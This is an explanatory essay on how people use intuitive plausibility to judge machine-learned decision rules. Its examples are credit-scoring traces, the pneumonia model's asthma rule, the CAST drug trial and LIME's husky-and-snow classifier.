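# How intuitive plausibility is used to judge whether a model's decision rule is justified

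## From describing a rule to judging it

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical models to score people. Many of these models are built with machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases which facts are associated with an outcome such as an unpaid loan. A model's decision rule is the relationship between the facts it receives and the score or decision it produces. Because nobody wrote the rule in advance, people have to judge whether it is a good one after the program has learned it. Reviewers and the people affected by the scores often do this by asking whether the rule makes sense to them. Intuitive plausibility is the sense that a rule fits what one already believes about how the world works. People can judge it quickly, and they seldom mention that they are using it as a test.

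We can try this on a rule from a German online furniture shop, which ships goods before collecting payment and so has to predict which customers will pay. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) analysed 270,399 of its purchases using information that customers leave when they register on a website, such as the type of device, the hour of the order and the form of the email address. They counted a customer as defaulting if the customer ignored three reminders and the shop passed the claim to a debt collector. Customers who typed their name and shipping address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. Orders placed at night had a default rate of 1.97%, compared with an average of 0.94%.

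These traces predict default well. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer. Guessing gets 50%. The credit bureau's score reached 68.3%, a model using only the website traces 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%.

The lower-case rule is easy to understand, but whether a shop may refuse someone credit because of it seems to depend largely on why the rule holds. Berg and colleagues link it to reputation, by analogy with research in which firms named after their owners did better than others, but they say they don't aim to identify a single channel. Haste could also explain the pattern, as could fraud, which accounts for some 10 to 15% of the defaults. If the pattern comes from fraudsters filling in forms in bulk, the rule gives the shop a useful way to detect fraud. If it comes instead from people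 with little schooling, or people writing German as a second language, most readers would think much less of the rule, even though its AUC would be the same.

### Explaining and justifying

An explanation describes the rule a model follows or why it reached a particular result, while a justification gives good reasons for using the rule. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification need not describe how anyone actually reached the decision.

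Lawyers tend not to separate explanation from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal writing about reason-giving, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. That suits a judge, who is supposed to both report and defend the grounds of a ruling. With a learned rule, it is easy to have one without the other. "The model lowers your score because you typed in lower case" could be an accurate explanation, but it doesn't justify the lower score. If that score led to a refusal, a clerk could give a decent justification by pointing to two old unpaid bills, but this would be a false explanation if the model never used them.

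Justifying a rule requires showing that it is valid, meaning that it predicts what it is meant to predict in the setting where people use it. This can be hard to establish. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of models meant to predict which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train these models on records of re-arrest, but police do not arrest all groups at the same rate for the same conduct, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be inaccurate about crime. Coston and colleagues consider validity a minimum condition of justified use, along with reliability over time and agreement with the values of the people concerned, including fairness.

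The furniture shop's rule looks fairly safe in this respect as long as the shop uses it to predict who will leave a furniture bill unpaid. A bank that used the rule for mortgages would need new evidence. A little exists, since the same traces also predict later changes in customers' credit scores.

### Too complex to follow, or too strange to judge

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article on which much of the later discussion rests, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two problems that people confuse when they complain that nobody can understand a model. A rule is *inscrutable* when it is too complex for a person to follow even with full access to it. This is different from secrecy, which a company can end by publishing the model, and from a reader's lack of technical training. Their minimum test of understanding is simulation, which means working out in one's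 head what the model would do with a given input. Simulation becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, and when the score does not change in steady proportion to an input, rises and then falls, or jumps.

The lower-case rule passes the simulation test but has no settled reason behind it. Selbst and Barocas use the word *nonintuitive* for relationships that people can read but cannot fit into a sensible story. They chose it over two more familiar words. They take "unintuitive" to describe a result that nobody expected but everybody understands once it is explained. For example, the shop's customers who arrived through links on sites such as price comparison services defaulted in 0.64% of cases, compared with 1.11% for those who arrived through paid advertisements, which may look odd until someone mentions impulse buying. "Counterintuitive" describes a result opposite to what people expect,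 as it would be if the customers with the best credit scores defaulted most.

In both of those cases, readers have a belief to compare with the finding, but they have none when a rule is nonintuitive, because they cannot begin to reason about it intuitively. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who predicted that marketers would choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The lower-case rule is arguably a milder case. Readers can easily, perhaps too easily, think of explanations for it, but the purchase data do not show which one is right.

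Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness also need different remedies. A simpler model, or a good summary of a complex one, addresses inscrutability. Neither makes a nonintuitive rule easier to make sense of, and simplification may even reveal how strange the rule is. Simplification still has to come first, because people can't judge whether a rule is plausible until they know what it is. Selbst and Barocas surveyed credit law, European data protection law and the technical work on interpretability, and found that nearly all of it was aimed at inscrutability.

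### How a description becomes a verdict

People often expect so much of explanations because, as the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued, an interpretable model at least lets them debate whether its grounds are acceptable. The central claim of Selbst and Barocas's article is about what happens in that debate.

An explanation of a model describes how it behaves, such as which facts raise a score and which lower it. The description leaves open why those relationships hold, so the reader fills the gap with a story based on prior knowledge. If the story is comfortable, the reader takes the relationship to be real and the decision to be well founded. If the story exposes a mistake, the reader rejects the rule. Either way, the reader judges the rule by a story that was not part of the explanation. In their phrase, intuition serves as "the unacknowledged bridge" from describing a rule to evaluating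 it.

To move from describing a rule to judging it by intuition, people need a feature (one of the model's inputs) they recognise, background knowledge about that feature, and a story that links it to the outcome. They have all three when the shop's data show that customers with Apple devices default less often than customers with Android devices (1.07% against 1.79%). Everybody knows what an iPhone is, and many people know that iPhone owners tend to have higher incomes, so they can easily infer that these customers default less because richer people find it easier to pay.

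Any of the three can be missing. An image model may respond to a pattern of pixels that no language has a word for, so there is no feature to recognise. Customers with a T-Online email address defaulted in only 0.51% of cases. A German reader who knows T-Online as a relatively expensive provider will find that natural, but the name means nothing to a foreigner. Selbst and Barocas illustrate the missing story with a hypothetical variant of a real model that counted asthma as a protection against dying of pneumonia. Doctors could see at once what was wrong with the real model. In the variant, the model gives weight to skin cancer instead. Doctors know a great deal about skin cancer and about pneumonia, but that knowledge doesn't help them interpret a link between the two, so they would be wrong either to dismiss it as a quirk of the data or to vouch for it.

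Selbst and Barocas still see value in intuition. People can draw on experience beyond the model's training data, notice when a relationship contradicts that experience, and propose and debate competing explanations for the same fact. But an explanation can feel coherent and still be false, and people accept chance findings that suit their beliefs and reject sound ones that are unfamiliar. Intuition helps least with patterns that people would not have thought of, which are often what organisations use machine learning to find. Reviewers who rely on intuition must then keep or discard strange rules by default. Selbst and Barocas propose looking beyond the model to documents that record how and why its developers built it as they did.

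### Whether a rule is valid and whether it is fair

So far, "makes sense" has covered both whether the rule is valid and whether it is fair to treat people according to it. Selbst and Barocas observe that intuition plays the same role in both debates, which may be why people move from one question to the other without noticing.

The iPhone story shows a problem that can arise when describing a rule turns into judging it. The story supports the rule's validity, because wealth is plausibly related to paying bills. But it also shows that the device is a proxy for income, which the model does not use directly. This gives anyone who thinks a shop should not sort customers by wealth a reason to object, and the objection gets stronger as the story becomes more convincing.

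In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a track coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Suppose that the faster runners in this year's group happen to prefer blue. The rule fits the group by coincidence and will fail on the next one, so it is not valid. Suppose instead that the only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. The rule looks just as silly, but colour now predicts speed reliably for as long as the supplier keeps to that scheme. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also ask whether using accurate criteria can still be unfair, for instance when the criteria rest on things people cannot change, such as their country of birth, and so leave them no way to earn a different decision.

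Social scientists use the term "face validity" for plausibility as a check on validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe it as a "sniff test" of whether measurements look plausible, which is necessary but far from sufficient. Coston and colleagues compare it to a statistical test that can only reject, because a measure that fails is invalid but one that passes may still be invalid. Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same check to evaluations of generative AI. They add that anyone can question how well a measure covers the underlying concept, but that this deeper check often requires subject expertise.

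The test needs care when it is used to reject a learned rule. Face validity in this tradition is mainly about the measure, and an unpaid furniture bill does look like a sensible sign of credit risk. Lower-case typing is an input, and an input can look absurd even when the model as a whole predicts a sensible outcome well. Selbst and Barocas make this point about hiring tests, where a model may bear a clear relationship to job performance although none of its individual features does. A strange feature is a good reason to check the data again, but it does not show by itself that the model is invalid.

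### Why causes would not settle it

A popular response is to require that rules rest on causes rather than mere correlations. This would exclude rules based on sneaker colour, which has no effect on speed, and presumably those based on lower-case typing. Proponents often assume that people would find the remaining rules sensible.

Selbst and Barocas think this is a mistake. What a person does may depend on mood, sleep, food and deliberate choice all at once, and a careful experiment can reveal a causal relationship as elaborate and unexpected as any pattern in historical data. A causal rule can therefore be nonintuitive. A rule can also be intuitive without being causal, as with the iPhone rule, which is easy to accept though nobody thinks owning the phone causes people to pay their bills.

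On their account, causal rules would predict more reliably because such models would be deterministic. That seems too strong, since many causes only raise the odds of their effects. The sneaker example gives a better reason to expect reliability. The colour rule stops working as soon as a second supplier opens, whereas a rule based on whatever makes runners fast has a better chance of surviving the change. This improves validity, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the rule is fair, and it doesn't guarantee that the rule will make sense.

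### Plausible and faithful explanations

Everything above assumes that the reader has an accurate description of the model. That is a small assumption for a short rule in a simple statistical formula, but a bigger one for a large neural network, because people usually read the output of a separate explanation method, which may describe the model incorrectly.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of such explanations. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its result. Either can occur without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a model will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but the model may not have used them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such reasons beside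 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and assumes they are the model's own. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. The raters don't already know how the model works, or they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure how convincing it is. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did.

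Better tests interfere with the model. One such test deletes the words an explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation of a complex model to fail such tests somewhere, because simplifying leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

The two qualities may still occur together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored them separately for explanations written by language models and found a positive correlation, but the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility.

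People can thus judge the plausibility of a rule or of the explanation of it, and confusing the two does particular harm when the rule is strange. A faithful explanation of a strange rule will sound unconvincing, as it should. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers nonetheless fit explanation methods to human intuition, promoting them by showing that they highlight the parts of an image a person would look at. A developer who chooses methods this way will tend to keep the ones that make any model look sensible. The reviewer then reads a reassuring explanation, thinks of a reason why the rule it describes would make sense, and approves a rule that the model does not follow.

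## Pneumonia risk and the asthma rule

Some models are simple enough to read without a separate explanation method. The best-known case of people catching a bad rule by reading a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, an organisation called Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes that project and reanalyses its data with newer methods.

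The aim was to help doctors decide whom to admit. Patients with a high risk of death would go to hospital, and the others would take antibiotics at home. Admitting everybody would add risk, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. For low-risk patients, treatment at home is cheaper and safer.

*The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) used a database of 772,000 patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, each trained on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested on 4,352 others. Caruana and colleagues later used the same 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They had 46 features for each patient, including age, heart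 rate, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray.

Neural networks predicted best. On one of the project's datasets, their AUC was 86%, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. On the 14,199 patients, they led by only about two percentage points. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

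A rule learned by a different model put them off. That model produced readable if-then rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the opposite, since both conditions affect breathing, but the pattern was true in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

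The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not find out what other faults the networks had. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia. A network that had learned from their good results might recommend sending them home, and nobody would have known to look for this error. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

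### How good care can make a high risk look low

Suppose patients with asthma do very badly at home and very well in intensive care, while hospital care makes only a small difference to other patients.

| Deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| If sent home | 250 | 120 |
| With the hospital care they usually get | 50 | 100 |

Hospital records contain only the second row, because everyone in them was treated in hospital. A model trained on those records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others, and both figures are correct for patients who receive the usual care. If the hospital has to treat 1,000 people at home and picks those with the lowest predicted risk, it will pick asthmatic patients, and 250 of them will die instead of the 50 who would have died in hospital. That is 200 extra deaths, compared with 20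 if it had picked 1,000 of the other patients.

A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how much admission would help, which is the difference between the two rows. The model estimates only the second row, so the rule is valid for predicting deaths under current practice but not for choosing whom to send home.

Accounts of the real case differ a little about the cause. Selbst and Barocas add that asthmatic patients came to hospital earlier because they monitored their breathing, which Caruana and colleagues do not mention for asthma. In the later article *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale, Caruana and colleagues say only that earlier and more intensive care *could* explain the pattern. Neither article gives figures on how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how soon they arrived. The explanation is very likely right, but readers accept it mostly because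 it makes medical sense, so the standard example of intuition exposing a bad rule also relies on intuition for its explanation.

### Reading a model one curve at a time

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that doctors could read as easily as the rules but that predicted as well as the inscrutable methods. They used a *generalized additive model*, which has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

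The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, p. The function g converts p into the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The x's are the patient's features, such as age or temperature, and β₀ is a starting score that is the same for every patient. Each f is a curve that shows how many points a feature adds to or subtracts from the score at each of its values.

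Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Allowing curves helps because many medical risks do not steadily rise or fall as a measurement increases. For example, both very low and very high body temperatures are dangerous, which a straight line cannot represent. The model remains readable because each feature has its own curve, which a doctor can look at without thinking about the other 45.

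The full version of the model also includes ten terms for pairs of features, which the fitting program selected from 1,035 possible pairs. One combines age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among other patients risk rises with age as usual. Amsterdam later used a related model to score welfare applications.

The age curve, for example, stays flat at −0.27 points up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A patient of 86 therefore scores 0.62 points more than one of 40. Since the points are logarithms of odds, the older patient's odds of dying are e^0.62, or about 1.86, times those of the younger patient if they are otherwise the same, leaving aside the pair terms that involve age.

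Caruana and colleagues show the asthma term as a graph and print no value for it, so this example assumes a drop of 0.3 points, which gives an odds ratio of e^−0.3, or about 0.74. If the model predicts a 10.9% risk for a patient without asthma, it predicts 8.3% for an otherwise identical patient with asthma. If a doctor deletes the term, both patients get 10.9%, and if the doctor reverses its sign, the patient with asthma gets 14.1%.

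On this dataset, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The full model had an AUC of 85.8%, and the version without pair terms had 85.4%. Two methods that combine many decision trees reached 84.9% and 84.6%, and logistic regression reached 84.3%.

The curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, but they would remove or change these terms only if further investigation confirmed it. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no patients in that range. Apparently whoever entered the data had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

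Some details of the model's risk curves have several possible explanations. Predicted risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because people of that age had recently retired and changed their health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump might also be an artefact of the model. Above 100, risk appears to fall. This is probably noise, since there were very few patients that old, but people who live that long may also be unusually robust. Caruana and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and they warn against interpreting the curves causally. Adding a feature and retraining the model could also change the shape of the other curves.

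### Changing the curves by hand

Wang and colleagues built a program called GAM Changer that lets doctors edit such curves. They can drag part of a curve up or down, smooth it, delete it, or force it to only rise or only fall, which lenders sometimes require. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after every change, shows which kinds of patients the change affects, and keeps a history of edits so that users can undo them.

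A physician and several researchers edited the pneumonia model, deleting the effect of asthma so that asthmatic patients received an average risk. They smoothed the jump in predicted risk at age 86, because the low scores just before it could have kept patients aged 81 to 86 out of hospital. They also raised the predicted risk for people over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The team had no proof that the fall in risk after 100 was false, but the physicians were unwilling to deny care to very old people without strong evidence that it was real.

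Wang and colleagues describe a second model, built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital, that predicted which of them should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The curve for temperature peaked at 96°F (about 35.6°C). The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be at higher risk than one at 95°F, so removed the peak. The curve for blood pressure also rose suddenly at very high values, where the readings were probably errors. The physician left that rise alone because a false alarm is safer than a missed case.

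The physician cut one unexplained rise and kept another. Both choices are defensible, but the second required a judgement about which mistakes are worse, as well as medical knowledge. That judgement changes with the disease. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms do much more harm in prostate cancer screening, so they might edit the same kind of curve the other way there.

People who agree on why a pattern makes sense can still disagree about whether to edit it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have no experience of repaying it. Two of those five raised the low scores anyway. One explained that the model should not punish people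 for having no debt, which is a view about fairness. Another participant kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask a finance expert before changing it. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### Evidence for an edit

If plausibility is not enough to justify deleting the asthma pattern, accuracy on test data cannot settle the question, because the pattern holds in that data too. Deleting it should, if anything, make the model slightly less accurate there, even though the change makes the model safer to use. The edit for people over 100 had this effect, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004 and producing two new false alarms among the 28 patients it affected. For this reason, Wang and colleagues regard accuracy on test data as secondary. They want to measure how edited models perform in their intended use, and they planned to do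 so with the sepsis model in a large hospital.

Different edits need different evidence. For the jump at 86, Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining the model on another sample of patients. If the jump disappears, it was probably an accident of the data. Retraining would not help with the asthma rule, because the pattern should reappear wherever hospitals treat asthmatic patients the same way. For that rule, an editor would want to know how sick the asthmatic patients were on arrival, what treatment they received, and what happened to the few who received ordinary care. The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, but Caruana and colleagues note that varying care this way just to collect better data is usually unethical.

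Even a very plausible explanation usually establishes only the direction in which to edit a model's rule. Doctors are sure that asthma should not lower the risk score, but they can't tell from this whether to add 0.3 points or 0.8. Wang and colleagues set the effect to zero and call this a conservative step that further experiments may show to be too small.

### If the surprising feature were skin cancer

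Selbst and Barocas's variation, which replaces asthma with skin cancer, is a harder test for this way of working. Suppose the curve for skin cancer lowers the score by the same 0.3 points. The physician can see and delete this term as easily as the asthma term, but has no explanation for the effect to help decide whether the term should stay.

Selbst and Barocas think the technical literature's default is to keep such rules, on the assumption that bad relationships will look bad. The physicians who used GAM Changer often did the opposite and smoothed out bumps they couldn't explain. One could also choose whichever version sends more patients to hospital, deleting the skin cancer term if it lowers the predicted risk and keeping it if it raises it. This default at least doesn't require anyone to explain the relationship, but it exposes some low-risk patients to the dangers of a hospital stay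 and doesn't establish whether the relationship is real.

With some effort, people can usually think of an explanation anyway. Perhaps patients with skin cancer see doctors more often, so someone notices their pneumonia early. This may be wrong, but it suggests checking whether these patients were less sick on arrival or received different treatment. The same check makes sense for every feature in the model, whether or not its curve looks strange. The asthma problem arose because one group received unusual care, and hospital records can reveal unusual care even when nobody has a theory about it. The records will not explain every strange rule, but a reviewer who checked all 46 features this way would depend much less on which ones look odd.

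### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people ask too much of explanations in medicine, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they understand nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors seldom understand their treatments that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. These treatments are justified by evidence that they work. London calls a blanket preference for models that doctors can understand a "lethal prejudice", because some patients will get worse care if a hospital chooses such a model over a more accurate one.

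London also thinks plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

On London's view, the model was right about what it had learned to predict, which was the risk of death under standard care, but it would have been a mistake to use it for a decision that needed a different prediction. London would therefore approve each model only for a specific task on which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific illness. London adds that readable models carry their own danger, because people who can follow a statistical association may mistake it for a cause they can act on.

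### The heart-rhythm trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a standard example of a plausible mechanism that misled doctors. Leefmann (2021) recounts it in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, drawing on the philosophers Jeremy Howick and Bennett Holman. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled with blood. Extra beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, and heart attack survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed these drugs widely, expecting them to save lives.

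The trial began in 1987. Its investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could continue only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 qualified, and the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the comparison, as the theory required.

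*Preliminary report* (1989) gives results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking one of them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

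Howick concludes that doctors should trust trials over mechanisms. Holman objects that the mechanism was never as widely accepted as Howick implies. A leading expert behind the theory had warned that only a minority of patients needed such treatment. Drug companies supported the organiser of a conference that persuaded the American regulator to accept a reduction in extra heartbeats as proof that a drug worked, and they promoted the theory heavily afterwards. If Holman is right, doctors found the theory convincing partly because companies had paid to make it look settled. This does not support using plausibility as a test, since people who judge a theory by how convincing it sounds seldom know why it sounds convincing.

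The trial's result also has limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of how doctors now use one of the drugs, argues that doctors have applied the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

### What accuracy on past data would have missed

CAST supports London's distrust of plausible explanations, but it also shows that the choice of test matters. The companies had tested their drugs by counting extra heartbeats, and the drugs did well on that measure. Investigators found the harm only when they counted deaths among patients randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

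Checking a model's accuracy on past records resembles the earlier kind of test. In the invented example above, the model predicts that 50 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients will die. If the hospital checks this against records it had set aside, it will find that about 50 of every 1,000 died, because those patients went to intensive care too. More records of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident. In a 2017 talk, Caruana described an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 95% on test data, and said it would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it first.

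London's proposal is stronger than a check against old records because it includes trials that compare a model with ordinary care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma rule, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and counting how many died. It might also have missed the problem. If asthmatic patients were a small share of the total, the model could have reduced deaths overall while increasing them in that group. The investigators would have noticed only if they had counted that group separately, which reading the rule would have prompted them to do.

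Hatherley and colleagues reply more broadly that better predictions help patients only if doctors respond to them well, and that doctors may ignore or misread a model they can't understand. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how doctors behave and needs testing like any other.

How much accuracy a hospital gives up for a readable model also varies. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), writing about the same project in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, stress the importance of the highest possible predictive performance. When the choice was between 86% and 77%, London's worry was serious, because the researchers were accepting many more wrong predictions for a model they could read. Twenty years later, on the 14,199 patients, they could have a model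 that was both accurate and readable.

A trial that counts deaths separately in each group can test a rule about skin cancer just as well as one about asthma, because, unlike reading the model, it doesn't depend on anyone being able to explain the rule. Reading the model first takes little effort and lets people remove a rule like the asthma one before it harms anyone, but the skin cancer rule would probably still be in the model when the trial began.

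## Wolves, huskies and snow in the background

People can't read an image classifier one curve at a time, as doctors could with the pneumonia model, because its inputs are thousands of pixel values and a single pixel means nothing on its own. To judge its rule, they need a separate method that describes what the classifier responds to. The best-known demonstration of such a method uses photographs of wolves and huskies.

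Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on image features taken from an early layer of Inception, a Google neural network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

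Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then repeated the questions after showing the same photographs with the parts that had counted most towards each answer marked as explanations. Three independent evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the background.

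| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, though the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Two students failed to name snow, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had noticed it. Because the students never saw a good classifier, we can't tell whether explanations help people separate good rules from bad ones or just make them warier of any rule that looks odd.

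Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to answering this. They trained a classifier to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. They then trained a second classifier after removing many such words. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out messages from the same groups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion that the researchers had collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%).

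Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. Others improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to religion, over three rounds that took each person an average of 3.6 minutes apiece. These results are better evidence for intuition than the husky test, because the researchers checked what people found plausible against accuracy on new data. It is still an easy case, since "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with belief in God.

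### How LIME produces an explanation

The method in both experiments is called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any model that a program can run repeatedly, and it doesn't need access to the model's internal workings. For a photograph, it has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
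3. Run the model on every copy and record its score, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the recorded scores from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.

Write f(z) for the model's score on a copy z, g(z) for the simple formula's score on it, and π(z) for the weight of that copy. The program chooses g to make this sum as small as possible:

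Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For example, take a photograph of a husky in snow with only two patches, the dog and the snow. The numbers are invented.

| Visible in the copy | Model's probability of "wolf" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 0.90 | 1 |
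| Snow only | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Dog only | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting formula for the wolf score is about 0.08 + 0.73 × snow + 0.08 × dog, where snow and dog are each 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. Showing the snow adds 73 percentage points to the score and showing the dog adds only 8, so the explanation would highlight the snow.

The formula describes the model only near this photograph, and only in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no choice of patches can explain the label. A straight-line formula will also fit badly if the model's score changes in a complicated way even among similar copies, although the program can measure and report the poor fit.

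The researchers tested LIME's faithfulness on text classifiers simple enough for them to know which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words, which is a good result, but the classifiers were much simpler than the neural networks people usually want explained.

### Why snow is an easy case

Selbst and Barocas give three reasons the husky example is so compelling. People can recognise snow in a picture, they know that snow is not part of a wolf, and they can easily explain the mistake, because wolves are more likely to live where there is snow.

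The last of these is a story about why the model went wrong, but the classifier actually used snow because the researchers had chosen photographs that would make it do so. Selbst and Barocas accept that the story about where wolves live may be untrue, but they describe the snow rule as something the researchers discovered, and don't mention that the researchers had deliberately trained the classifier to use it.

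They also admit in a footnote that, while writing the passage, they remembered the finding but disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in snow, and had to look it up. They take this to suggest that the story would have been equally compelling the other way round. This seems right, since huskies pull sleds and snow behind a husky looks natural.

The footnote weakens the story about habitat more than the case for rejecting the classifier. Whichever animal stood in the snow, a classifier that relies on the background will fail when the background changes, and anyone can check this without the story by using a photograph of a wolf on grass. But if people find a story and its opposite equally convincing, their conviction is poor evidence that they know why a model learned its rule.

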